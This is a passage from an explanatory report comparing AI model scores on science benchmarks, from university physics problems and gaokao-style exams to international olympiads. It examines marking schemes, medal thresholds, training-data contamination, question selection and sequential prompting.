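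o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for first on SciVQR overall with 79.3 percent, and GPT-4o scored 60.7 percent. These scores are far higher than those on PhyX, partly because most SciVQR questions are multiple choice. On PhyX, o4-mini's score rose from 45.8 to 86.9 percent when it could choose among four options.

### Where university physics stands

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Navaz and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study that tested models released between 2024 and late 2025 on exam-style problems in classical mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. The study began with 30 problems, six of which had figures, and later reused 18 of the 30. Another 15 new problems could be solved only with the diagram. Each model wrote three solutions to every problem, and people marked them using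 a scheme that gave points for intermediate steps but none for a correct final number reached by faulty reasoning.

| Problems | Model | Mechanics | Electromagnetism | Quantum mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, mostly text | GPT-4o | 85.2% | 55.7% | 85.1% |
| 30, mostly text | o3-mini-high | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.8% |
| 18 of the 30 | ChatGPT-5.1 | 98.7% | 98.0% | 100% |
| 18 of the 30 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 99.4% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
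| 15 with diagrams | GPT-4o | 80.8% | 87.4% | 81.5% |
| 15 with diagrams | ChatGPT-5.1 | 95.8% | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| 15 with diagrams | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 100% | 100% | 96.3% |

By early 2025, models were scoring close to full marks on the text problems. They did well on quantum mechanics, which students tend to find the most intimidating of the three topics, because at this level it is mostly algebra. Electromagnetism was harder. On one problem, almost every early model lost the same mark, for the direction of an induced current, and the models of late 2025 still sometimes got it wrong. Models also repeatedly lost credit for not stating explicitly that light is an electromagnetic wave, an artefact of the mark scheme. Some models may have seen the original 30 problems in training, since these came from earlier research at the same university, but the diagram problems were new.

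Donaldson and colleagues conclude that diagrams are no longer a fundamental barrier. Part of their evidence is a circuit problem on which 2024 models scored between 12 and 15 percent. A year later, Gemini 3.0 Pro solved a visual version of it perfectly. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the paper describes the first test as text-only, and GPT-4o also did much better once it worked directly from the drawing. The early models probably failed partly because they were given only text.

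The results on the new diagram problems are easier to compare, since all the models were given the same drawings. In one problem, a horizontal force pushes an object on a slope. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often took the force to be parallel to the slope, which is the more common textbook arrangement, and so got the calculations wrong. ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro read the arrow correctly. With only five problems per subject, a model that occasionally misreads diagrams could still get a perfect score.

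The same models also marked solutions, starting with GPT-4o's, using the mark scheme. The early markers were far too generous. The line of best fit for o1's marks gives about 88 percent to a solution that a person would give zero. By late 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro differed from the human mark by 7.6 percentage points on average. ChatGPT-5.1 was still lenient with bad work, and its fitted line gives 31 percent to a solution that a person would give zero. Better models are only one reason for the improvement. In the first round, each marker graded three solutions at once, so the quality of one could affect the mark for the next. In the later round, it graded them one at a time.

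Donaldson and colleagues then tested the models on handwritten scripts that they had constructed themselves rather than collected from students. The multimodal models and human markers gave nearly the same marks to flawless scripts but disagreed more on flawed ones, especially in electromagnetism. One script used 0.16 metres for a distance that the question gave as 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a slip and awarded four marks out of five, while the human marker awarded one. Another human marker might well have agreed with the model. When a script omitted a required step in a relativity problem, every model gave it seven marks out of 13.

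### Knowledge, calculation and the reading of figures

University-level tests can separate knowledge from calculation to some extent, because the sciences depend on them in different proportions. SciVQR offers a fairly direct experiment with Keye-VL-1.5-8B, a small open model whose long reasoning can be switched off. With it on, the model gained 31 points in mathematics and 24 in physics, but only five in geography. The pattern is similar between models:

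| SciVQR subject | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.4% | 84.5% |
| Physics | 50.3% | 77.7% |
| Chemistry | 60.1% | 85.4% |
| Geography | 67.8% | 76.5% |
| Biology | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| Astronomy | 66.5% | 71.0% |

Mathematics was GPT-4o's weakest subject but the second best for o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length. Longer reasoning evidently helps most with questions that have to be worked out. It helps less with a question about soil types, for example, though there was some gain even in biology and geography.

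Sorting individual mistakes by cause works much less well. Shen and colleagues attributed 38.5 percent of GPT-4o's errors on PhyX to a lack of knowledge, while Guo and colleagues attributed only two of 100 errors by the same model on SciVQR to that cause. The questions differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. One SciVQR error shows how much the classification depends on how "lack of knowledge" is defined. GPT-4o had to combine two steps of a chemical reaction, one with a potential of 1.15 volts for two electrons and one with 0.74 volts for four. It added the potentials and got 1.89 volts, but they should be weighted by the number of electrons, which gives (2 × 1.15 + 4 × 0.74)/6 = 0.88 volts. Guo and colleagues call this a lack of knowledge, but someone else could just as easily call it faulty reasoning with a known law.

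The share of errors due to misread figures is no more reliable. Shen and colleagues put it at 39.6 percent for GPT-4o on PhyX, but they list the cable question under both visual and text errors. The text alone specifies that the cable is light and the axis stationary, so it is hard to see what GPT-4o could have misread in the drawing.

A high score on questions with pictures is also poor evidence that a model reads pictures well. Five of the six illustrated problems in the original London set could be solved from the text alone. The best models of late 2025 lost so few marks to errors in knowledge and calculation on these standard problems that the remaining differences between them came from details such as a misplaced connection in a circuit or the direction of a current.

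## How well do models do on gaokao-style school exams?

Reported scores on school exam questions vary widely. In 2025 the best model on one collection of Chinese high school questions got 41 percent right. In June 2026 two models scored 708 out of 750 on a full set of papers from the gaokao, China's college entrance exam.

All gaokao candidates take Chinese, mathematics and English, worth 150 points each, and three further subjects worth 300 points in total. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (Zhang, Li et al., 2023) describes the older system, in which science students took physics, chemistry and biology, and humanities students took politics, history and geography. Guangdong and many other provinces now use a "3+1+2" format, where students choose either physics or history and then two more subjects. Each exam has an objective part, mostly multiple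 choice, and a free-response part in which teachers give marks for the working as well as the result.

The gaokao is well suited to building benchmarks. New papers come out every June, so models trained before then cannot have seen them. The questions come with official answers and marking rules, and millions of students take the exam each year.

### The first gaokao benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues built GAOKAO-Bench from the national papers of 2010 to 2022. It has 1,781 objective and 1,030 free-response questions, all in text. Two teachers marked each free response, and the researchers averaged the two marks.

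A model's exam-style total is calculated by multiplying the share of marks it earned on each part of each subject by the points that part carries in the exam, then adding the results. Suppose a mathematics paper has 60 points of objective questions and 90 points of free response. GPT-4 earned 53.7 percent of the objective marks and 24.1 percent of the free-response marks in science-track mathematics, so it would score 0.537 × 60 + 0.241 × 90, or about 54 points out of 150.

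GPT-4 scored 447 out of 750 in the sciences and 485 in the humanities. Each total combines 13 years of questions and leaves out the pictures, so neither is a score on a real exam paper.

*GAOKAO-MM* (Zong and Qiu, 2024) collects 646 multiple-choice questions with 897 images from gaokao papers from 2010 to 2023. The questions cover eight subjects, and the images include maps, circuit diagrams, function graphs and photographs. GPT-4V scored highest of the ten models tested, at 48.1 percent.

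| Subject | GPT-4, text, objective | GPT-4, text, free response | GPT-4V, questions with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (science track for text) | 53.7% | 24.1% | 45.0% |
| Physics | 55.5% | 56.7% | 26.7% |
| Chemistry | 44.4% | 35.0% | 41.8% |
| Biology | 80.7% | 85.6% | 38.1% |
| Geography | 80.0% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| History | 75.6% | 63.1% | 79.4% |

Physics was GPT-4V's weakest science, partly because of the answer format. GAOKAO-MM's physics questions can have more than one correct option, while those in mathematics, chemistry and biology have exactly one. Four options allow 15 combinations, so a random guess at a physics question succeeds about 7 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. The biology score comes from only 21 questions and could easily be ten points off.

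The overall score also depends heavily on the mix of subjects, because geography and physics make up 61 percent of the questions. Zong and Qiu found that models were most consistently weak on mathematical drawings. The top four models all scored above their own averages on maps, but none did well on function graphs or geometric shapes.

Zong and Qiu also found that a model's accuracy could vary by up to 20 points between exam years, and suggested that the models are too sensitive to the wording and images. Chance is a simpler explanation. With only about 46 questions per year, each yearly score has a standard error of about seven points, so a spread of 20 points over a decade is not unusual.

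*SceMQA* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is an English counterpart. Its 1,045 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology come from free online material for college entrance tests, and each has one image. Several questions often share the same image, so a model can't infer the question from a familiar image. GPT-4V again scored highest, with 60.8 percent on the multiple-choice questions and 36.0 percent on the free-response ones. Allowing for lucky guesses, it solved about half of the multiple-choice questions, so the gap between the formats is smaller than it looks. GPT-4V's worst topics involved either reading a figure, as in optics, or calculating, as in integration.

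### Harder questions

The benchmarks of 2025 cover much the same school material, but their builders deliberately looked for difficult questions.

*MMSciBench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,482 questions in mathematics and physics, about a quarter of them with an image. Teachers had rated the difficulty of each question from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those rated 0.7 or above. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best overall score, 63.8 percent.

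Gemini got 73.2 percent of the text questions right and 36.9 percent of the illustrated ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that models have trouble combining text and images, but the two sets contain different questions, so the images may not explain the whole gap. Free-response questions, which are harder for models, make up 39 percent of the illustrated set and 17 percent of the text set. Judging by Gemini's average score on each format, the difference in question format accounts for about five points of the 36-point gap.

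The error analysis also suggests that the models' weakness is not mainly visual. Ye and colleagues examined 40 questions that every model had failed and attributed 77 percent of the errors to reasoning and 7.5 percent to misreading the image. Half of the questions had no image, so misreading accounted for perhaps 15 percent of the errors on illustrated questions, which is still low. The illustrated questions may simply require harder reasoning, for example about shapes in space.

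*Multi-Physics* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,412 multiple-choice questions selected from over 2,000 school practice, mock exam and physics competition papers. The questions all include images and cover 11 high school topics. A model gets half a mark if it selects some of the correct options and no wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.4 percent, compared with 62.2 percent for o4-mini and 27.1 percent for GPT-4o. Gemini did best on gravitation (93.0 percent) and worst on magnetic fields (70.6 percent).

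Luo and colleagues also checked the models' working. In one problem, two connected objects start at rest. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly assumed that both would have the same acceleration and got the direction of a force wrong, but these mistakes happened to lead to the correct option. o4-mini assumed that the tension in a rope can't change suddenly, and chose a wrong option.

The 41 percent score comes from *MME-SCI* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited three students who had scored in the top 0.1 percent on the gaokao, had them work through mock papers, and kept the questions they got wrong or found confusing. The resulting 1,019 questions cover mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with versions in five languages. The researchers used mock papers because real gaokao papers circulate so widely that models have probably trained on them. Most of the questions (83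 percent) date from 2025.

ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 scored highest, with 38.9 percent when given the text and image separately and 41.3 percent when given the whole question as a screenshot. Magnetic fields were again a weak point, and o4-mini got only five of 33 such questions right. Ruan and colleagues attributed about half of Doubao's errors to faulty reasoning and 5 percent to calculation.

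These scores may understate what the models can do. The researchers limited each reply to 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), so a model that reasons at length may run out of space before it answers. Their way of choosing questions also tends to pick up ones whose reference answer is wrong, since excellent students "fail" those too. This selection method would make human scores on MME-SCI low as well, so 41 percent is weak evidence of how a model compares with an ordinary gaokao candidate.

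### OmniPhys and the drawing of diagrams

*OmniPhys* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent of these collections, with 15,246 Chinese physics questions and 19,850 images. About 60 percent of the questions are from senior high school, 30 percent from junior high school and 10 percent from university. The researchers removed any question that two small multimodal models both solved, as well as questions whose solutions GPT-4 could find on the web.

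On the objective questions, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest answer score, 81.7 percent. Chen and colleagues also report how often a model both answers correctly and shows every required step. On this stricter measure, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.8 percent and GPT-5.2 fell from 64.2 to 39.4 percent.

GPT-5.1's answer score of 50.3 percent is surprisingly low, given that ChatGPT-5.1 got about 95 percent on the illustrated university problems in the London study. It also did worse than the older o4-mini, which scored 62.8 percent. The questions are harder than average for their level, but that doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than an older model from the same company. Chen and colleagues used the models through their programming interfaces, where the user can choose how much a model reasons, so GPT-5.1 may have run with little or no extended reasoning. The instructions were also in English, while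 the problems were in Chinese.

Physics exams often ask students to draw as well, and 761 of the OmniPhys tasks test this. The model receives a figure and has to return an edited version. In one task, the figure shows a lens and a ray of light from a point A. The model must draw a second ray from A to find the image of A, which forms where the two rays meet after passing through the lens.

Chen and colleagues show drawings from four models. Two got the focus wrong, and the other two added lines that don't belong. Three physics graduate students graded the drawings of five image models, and the average grades ranged from 0.10 to 0.29 out of 1, with Gemini 3 Pro Image highest. GPT-5.1 gave the same models 0.51 to 0.75. The two sets of grades are not strictly comparable, because the students judged physical correctness and GPT-5.1 judged whether the drawing followed the instructions. Still,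 performance in these tests was clearly much worse on drawing than on answering.

### Whole papers in 2026

Selected questions can't show what total a model would get in the exam. For a stricter test, *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) used complete papers in all subjects, including questions with images, and tested only models released before the exam. Experienced gaokao examiners marked the free responses. Students' scores fell more predictably than the models' as questions got harder, so a model and a student with the same total may have lost marks on quite different questions.

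The most complete test on the 2026 gaokao papers is reported in *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), an article in the Guangdong newspaper Yangcheng Evening News. The newspaper's education research institute gave eight models the papers in all subjects, and two experienced teachers independently marked the free responses without knowing which model had written them. In the physics track, which included chemistry and biology, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for first with 708 points. That score would put them among the very top students, whose results Guangdong withholds. In the history track, only Spark X2 scored above 700.

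Most models did about equally well on the easy and medium mathematics questions, but their scores differed on the long problems at the end of the paper. Some models skipped steps or used methods from outside the school syllabus, which can lose marks even when the answer is correct. Spark X2 lost 2 of the 17 points on the final problem because it used university notation. On the Chinese essay, all eight models scored between 53 and 57 out of 60.

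The test has several weaknesses:

- The newspaper reconstructed the papers by comparing several copies circulating online, so some questions may differ from the real ones.
- It had no complete Guangdong geography paper and used one from Shandong instead. This affects the history-track totals but not the 708 points, since the physics track did not include geography.
- Each model answered only once. Another attempt could change the ranking, because the leading models were close together.
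- The models ran in their public web versions, and the newspaper did not report whether web search was off. By then, solutions to the papers may have been online.

The newspaper also did not report whether it gave the models the images. The models probably had the information from the images in some form. Even the best model on Multi-Physics fell to 65.6 percent without images, and similar losses in the sciences would be hard to reconcile with a total only 42 points below the maximum. But someone could have typed out descriptions of the figures, so the score of 708 is not firm evidence that the models read diagrams well.

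A second test that June covered Chinese, mathematics and English, but not physics, chemistry or biology. The Chinese technology site Zhidx reported in *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) that Yuanbao, an assistant from Tencent, scored 142 out of 150 in Chinese and 150 on both mathematics papers it tried. Zhidx also worked from versions of the questions posted online, and it did not name the other models in its comparison. The result supports the high mathematics scores in the newspaper's test.

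Zhidx examined Yuanbao's working in detail, which shows what a perfect mark can include. In one multiple-choice question, the solver must split the numbers 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 into six pairs whose sums increase by a constant d, and choose d from 2, 4, 6 and 8. The numbers add up to 108. If the smallest sum is u, the six sums add up to 6u + 15d, so 2u + 5d = 36.

Yuanbao then tried the options one by one. With d = 8, u would be −2, which is impossible. With d = 6, u would be 3, but the smallest possible sum is 1 + 3 = 4. With d = 2, u would be 13, but two odd numbers can't add up to an odd number. With d = 4, u is 8, and the pairs (3, 5), (1, 11), (3, 13), (5, 15), (7, 17) and (9, 19) work. A sensible candidate would do the same under time pressure, though the method relies on having the options.

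On another question, about lines crossing three circles, Yuanbao said that exactly five lines met a condition, but there are more. The question only required showing that there were more than three, so Yuanbao lost no marks for the error.

### Why the totals are so much higher

The gap is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Physics, chemistry and biology account for 300 of the 750 points in the physics track. Even if the two leading models each lost all 42 of their missing points in those subjects, they still earned 86 percent of the science marks, only a few points above Gemini 3 Pro's answer score on OmniPhys. The much lower scores on other benchmarks have several possible causes, some better supported than others.

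Newer models tend to score higher, but not always. On the same Multi-Physics questions, marked the same way, GPT-4o scored 27.1 percent and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.4 percent. On the illustrated mathematics questions in MMSciBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33.7 percent and o1, released a few months later, scored 67.4 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 37.6 percent on those questions, although it was newer than o1.

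Publication delays make the benchmarks look more current than they are. The conference version of *MME-SCI* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came out in March, but its abstract gives scores for o4-mini, a model that was almost a year old by then. Even OmniPhys, the newest of the collections, tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so its results cover none of the eight models in the newspaper's test.

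The choice of questions matters about as much. Three models appear in both Multi-Physics and MME-SCI, so their physics scores show how much two sets of Chinese high school questions can differ:

| Model | Multi-Physics | MME-SCI, physics only |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 62.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 17.1% |

Multi-Physics gives half marks for incomplete answers, which raises its scores somewhat, and MME-SCI limits the length of replies, which may have lowered its scores. But the gaps of 33 to 38 points are so large that the main cause is probably the selection of questions that top students had found difficult. A real exam includes many easier questions as well as hard ones, because it has to rank average students too.

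OmniPhys includes a subset of about a tenth of its questions, chosen mainly because five leading models often failed them. Gemini 3 Pro's average score fell from 80.4 percent on the full set to 34.7 percent on the subset. As with GPT-4o on EMMA, the selection probably relied partly on the model's own failures, so the drop overstates how hard the questions are.

All-or-nothing marking is a third cause of the low scores, at least for long solutions. On the OmniPhys free-response questions, GPT-5.2's solutions contained 69.4 percent of the required steps on average, but only 29.5 percent of the solutions contained all of them. A gaokao examiner who gives marks for steps would give a score much closer to 69.4 percent. All-or-nothing marking can't explain the low scores on single-choice questions, where an examiner gives no partial credit either.

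There is little evidence that showing the whole question as an image lowers the best models' scores. The four commercial models in MME-SCI averaged 33.5 percent with screenshots and 33.2 percent with separate text and images, and Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro scored five points higher with screenshots. Open models lost about three to four points on average, perhaps because they were worse at reading the printed text.

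## How do models compare with olympiad medallists?

The best models of 2026 score well above the gold-medal threshold on the theory papers of the international science olympiads, and on some papers they outscore every human contestant. Yet the top score on one olympiad-level benchmark from the same year is about 50 percent. This difference is partly due to how olympiads work.

### What the contestants sit

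The IPhO's theory and experimental exams last five hours each, according to the Singapore Ministry of Education (2026). The theory paper has only three problems, but each has a long series of subparts. In *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) count 23 subparts in the 2026 paper. Because later subparts often build on earlier ones, a wrong assumption at the start can lose a contestant many marks.

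The official marking schemes soften this somewhat by giving points, often fractions of a point, for particular steps. A marker can also give credit for a later step that follows correctly from an earlier wrong result. On one subpart of the 2025 paper, GPT-5 had the theory right but read off the wrong point on a curve, and the human markers gave it 0.3 points out of 0.5. On another problem, it wrote detailed equations but missed that the total force had to stay constant, and it got nothing for two subparts worth a point each.

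ScienceArena, like HiPhO, leaves out the experimental exam, which requires apparatus. Chandler (2025) reports in *France hosts 55th International Physics Olympiad* that the 2025 contestants dropped steel balls into sand to find how crater size depends on the ball's energy. The 2026 experiment was about gas laws and vapour pressure. Simmons (2026) reports in *High schoolers compete in European and International Physics Olympiads* that some of the kits were faulty and the organisers had to revise the scoring.

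Medals depend on rank. At the International Chemistry Olympiad (IChO), the top 10 to 12 percent of contestants win gold, the next 20 to 22 percent silver and the next 30 to 32 percent bronze, so most contestants win a medal. According to the IChO's *Protocol of the Scientific Committee on the Final Results* (2026), the theory exam counts for 60 points and the practical for 40. The 363 contestants of 2026 averaged 33.6 percent on theory, and a total of 67.95 points was enough for gold.

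A contestant can therefore win gold despite making many mistakes. The threshold also depends on who competes. All five members of the US team won gold at the 2025 IPhO, but the team skipped the 2026 event because of a travel advisory for Colombia.

### From OlympiadBench to HiPhO

The first large olympiad benchmarks with pictures did not use medals. OlympiadBench, by Chaoqun He and colleagues (2024), has mathematics and physics problems in English and Chinese. OlympicArena, by Zhen Huang and colleagues (2024), covers more subjects. Yu and colleagues criticise both for relying on old exams. OlympiadBench's IPhO problems stop at 2021 and its Asian olympiad problems at 2015, so newer models may well have trained on them. OlympiadBench scores only final answers. OlympicArena also scores steps, but it uses a list of steps written by GPT-4 instead of an official olympiad marking scheme.

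HiPhO, which Yu and colleagues built in response, contains 13 exam papers from seven competitions. They chose only competitions that had published human scores, so they could compare each model's total with the medal thresholds. Seven of the papers have official marking schemes. Where possible, a language model grades each solution twice, once on the final answer and once on the steps, and the higher score counts.

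The table shows six of the 13 papers. The 2025 column gives the best score in the original study, and the last column gives the later result for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

| Paper | Maximum | Gold threshold | Best contestant | Best model, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPhO 2025 | 30 | 19.7 | 29.2 | 22.7 | 25.2 |
| Asian olympiad 2025 | 30 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 28.3 |
| European olympiad 2025 | 30 | 16.5 | 27.0 | 14.9 | 21.0 |
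| Pan Pearl River Delta olympiad 2025 | 100 | 41.5 | 81.0 | 60.3 | 66.3 |
| Pan Pearl River Delta mechanics test 2025 | 100 | 52.0 | 62.0 | 72.1 | 86.0 |
| F=MA 2025 | 25 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 22.8 | 23.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in 2025, with 12 golds and a silver. Its 22.7 points on the IPhO paper were enough for gold, but 21 of the 37 human gold medallists scored higher. Yu and colleagues found that it scored 86 percent on problems without a figure and 67 percent on those where the figure held necessary data. It scored 55 percent in optics and at least 79 percent in every other field.

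The number of golds is a crude measure because the competitions differ so much in difficulty. GPT-4o won one gold, on the fairly easy F=MA test, with a score of 15.0. On the mechanics test, which is for younger students, even some open models beat the best contestant.

On some exams the comparison is also unfair to the models. Yu and colleagues removed experimental and drawing tasks, so models could earn at most 43.5 of the 72 points on the 2025 Nordic-Baltic exam. The gold threshold is 28.6 points, about two thirds of the points available to models but only 40 percent of those available to contestants. The best contestant scored 53.2, more than the maximum for a model.

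Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *P1-VL* that Gemini 3 Pro has since won gold on all 13 exam papers, based on its average score over eight attempts at each problem. They also trained an open model, P1-VL, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and using 8,033 physics problems, about half of them from olympiads up to 2023. The model attempted the problems repeatedly, and the training reinforced solutions that ended in correct answers.

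The larger version of P1-VL won 12 golds and a silver, the best result for an open model that takes images. Qwen3-VL, the model it was built on, had already won ten golds. The extra training raised the average exam score from 33.9 to 39.3 points, compared with 42.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. A system in which several copies of P1-VL check and revise each other's solutions reached 40.9. None of the olympiads used for training come from the years HiPhO covers. However, Luo and colleagues followed the model's HiPhO scores during training, which could have slightly inflated the final result if those scores influenced their choices.

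### Problems with several pictures

The score of about 50 percent comes from OMIBench, Chen and colleagues' collection of over 1,300 problems from biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics competitions. Every problem has at least two images, and the average is about three. Gemini 3 Pro, which also won gold on every HiPhO paper, had the highest score at 50.5 percent. It scored 75.7 percent on OlympiadBench, where fewer than one problem in twenty has several images.

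The difficulty seems to come partly from having to connect the images. Models did better when Chen and colleagues pasted all the images for each problem into a single large one, which left the information unchanged. They attributed 13 percent of the wrong answers to misreading an image, 29 percent to failing to link images and 41 percent to faulty logic.

These results conflict less with the HiPhO medals than they seem. Half marks would have earned gold on the 2025 Pan Pearl River Delta paper and silver at the IPhO. HiPhO also gives credit for correct steps in a failed solution, while OMIBench counts only the final answer. And many HiPhO problems have no figure, or one that only illustrates the text.

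Human experts still outperform the models on these problems. On a sample of 52, the experts got more than 80 percent right and Gemini 3 Pro got 48 percent (25 problems), a difference too large to plausibly be chance. Trained non-experts scored just over 57 percent, but with so few problems, their lead over the model could easily be luck.

### Thirteen competitions, fourteen models

ScienceArena, released in August 2026, is the broadest comparison with medallists so far. Zhao and colleagues collected seven physics exams, five chemistry exams and one biology exam, ranging from the international olympiads to national contests in China, India and the United States. Software converted the official PDFs into text, and former olympiad medallists checked the questions, figure descriptions, solutions and point totals. A language model graded the physics and chemistry answers with the official marking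 schemes, after a trial in which it gave totals close to those from human medallists.

The fourteen models came out between December 2025 and May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average over all 13 papers, 88.7 percent, and MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest, 62.7 percent. The results on the international papers were as follows.

| Paper | Maximum | Gold threshold used | Best contestant, theory | Best model | Models above gold |
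|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPhO 2025 | 30 | 23.4 | 29.2 | 29.45 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 6 of 14 |
| IChO 2025 | 60 | 36.6 | 57.1 | 48.95 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 8 of 14 |
| IBO 2023 | 453 | 354.7 | 395.4 | 431 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 8 of 14 |
| IPhO 2026 | 30 | none | not given | 29.75 (six models) | not given |
| IChO 2026 | 60 | 36.6, from 2025 | 56.15 | about 55.1 (GPT-5.5) | 11 of 14 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 points on the IPhO 2025 paper, a quarter of a point more than the human winner, but the lead is too small to mean much. The model scored 27.30 on apparently the same paper in a separate comparison of prompting methods by Zhao and colleagues. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) describes a simple system built around the same model that got full marks in all five runs, though Huang warns that the problems may have been in the model's training data. Gemini 3.1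 Pro is clearly near the top of the human range on this paper, but whether it is above the winner is an open question.

The number of models that would win gold on that paper depends on the threshold. Zhao and colleagues use 23.4 points and Yu and colleagues use 19.7, although both say their figures come from theory scores. Eleven of the fourteen models would win gold at the lower threshold, compared with six at the higher one. The higher threshold can't be the lowest theory score among the gold medallists, since 16 of the 37 scored 22.7 or less. Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at it.

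Models have their largest lead in biology, where seven beat the IBO winner, the best by about 36 points. Answers on the IBO exam are choices, true-or-false judgements or short numbers, so there is no working to mark and a solver can often eliminate options. All seven models that beat the winner can take images, while all six that can't fell short of gold. Access to the figures doesn't seem to explain this, because Zhao and colleagues list the IBO among the exams they gave to every model as text. The models that take images may simply know more biology.

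In chemistry, the best model was still eight points behind the winner in 2025, mainly because of questions about molecular structure. By the 2026 paper, the gap to the best contestant was about one point, which is within the uncertainty of the grading. When six models graded the same answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average totals ranged from 54.4 to 57.1 points, a range that includes the best contestant's 56.15.

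The medals for the IChO 2026 paper are based on the 2025 thresholds, although the official 2026 results were available. Using the 2026 results would not change which models get gold. The lowest theory score of any 2026 gold medallist was 32.36, and the threshold would have been about 35.5 if the 41 golds had gone to the highest theory scores. Eleven models scored above 40 points and the other three scored below 32.

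Zhao and colleagues assign no medals for the IPhO 2026 exam. Six models tied at 29.75 points, so the exam can no longer separate the leaders. GPT-5.5 got that score in each of three complete runs, while Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 2.5 points.

The 2025 European olympiad was much harder for the models. The best score was 23.6 out of 30, and eight of the fourteen models scored below 16.5, which Yu and colleagues give as the gold threshold. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scored only 8.2, although it scored 28.4 on the Asian paper and 26.1 on the IPhO paper of the same year. A gold-level score on one physics olympiad therefore seems to be weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

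### One subpart at a time

Unlike olympiad contestants, the models in ScienceArena received the physics and chemistry problems one subpart at a time, answering each before they got the next. The earlier questions and their own answers stayed in the context, but nobody corrected their mistakes along the way.

Zhao and colleagues compared this method with one-shot prompting, where the model gets the whole problem and writes a single solution. They tested four models on four exam papers: the IPhO, the IChO and the Chinese national olympiads in physics and chemistry. Answering in sequence scored higher in all 16 comparisons. The table gives the gain in percentage points of the maximum score.

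| Model | IPhO | IChO | Chinese chemistry | Chinese physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.4 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.4 | 17.6 | 13.2 | 6.9 |

The average gain is about nine points. On the IPhO paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 24.19 to 27.30 points, and the scores of Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 rose from below the 23.4-point gold threshold to above it.

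Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to the focused attention each subpart gets. This is plausible, but they did not test it against other explanations. A model that answers in sequence writes a separate reply to each subpart, which gives it more room to reason than a single reply would. It is also less likely to skip a subpart or leave out an intermediate result that earns points.

On the long Chinese physics exam paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained almost 19 points but GPT-5.5 gained about one, so room to reason is probably not the whole explanation. The method can't correct a model that starts from the wrong physical picture, because the mistaken answer remains visible to the model and later answers tend to build on it.

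The size of the effect is also uncertain because the scores for sequential answering on the Chinese chemistry paper differ a lot between the main results and the prompting comparison: 72.3 against 57.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 70.6 against 57.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Zhao and colleagues don't say why, but something else in the setup evidently matters more than the order of the questions. Sequential answering still scored higher in all sixteen comparisons, which is good evidence that it helps.

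### Missing figures and old papers

For nine of the 13 exam papers, including the IPhO and IChO of 2025, every model was given text only, with figures replaced by descriptions. The instructions for preparing the text called for descriptions explicit enough for a solver who can't see the figure. Such descriptions may give models information that contestants had to work out themselves. For example, one question on the IPhO 2025 paper asks for the size and speed of bubbles, which contestants had to measure in a picture. A model working from text can't answer it unless the description supplies those measurements.

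The 29.45 points are therefore a score for physics reasoning and say little about reading diagrams. (In a small separate test, models did about as well with careful descriptions as with the images.)

On the four remaining papers, all from 2026, the eight models that take images received the original pages, and the other six again received only text. GPT-5.5 had the best average on these four, 93.3 percent, although it ranked fifth across all 13 papers. Three of the six models that tied for first on the IPhO 2026 paper received no figures.

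The older exams may also have been in the models' training data. All fourteen models came out after the problems and official solutions of the 2025 IPhO and IChO were public. The 2026 scores are more convincing because those olympiads took place in July, two months after the newest model came out. Zhao and colleagues still don't treat them as a clean test, because they had no exact training dates and a company can update a model without changing its name.

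They accept only one result as a test on unseen papers, and only in a narrow sense. Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, before the IChO theory exam on 10 July and the IPhO theory exam on 21 July. Human medallists graded the model's answers. It scored 36.71 points in chemistry, where the gold threshold was 36.6, and 24.1 in physics, where the threshold was 23.4.

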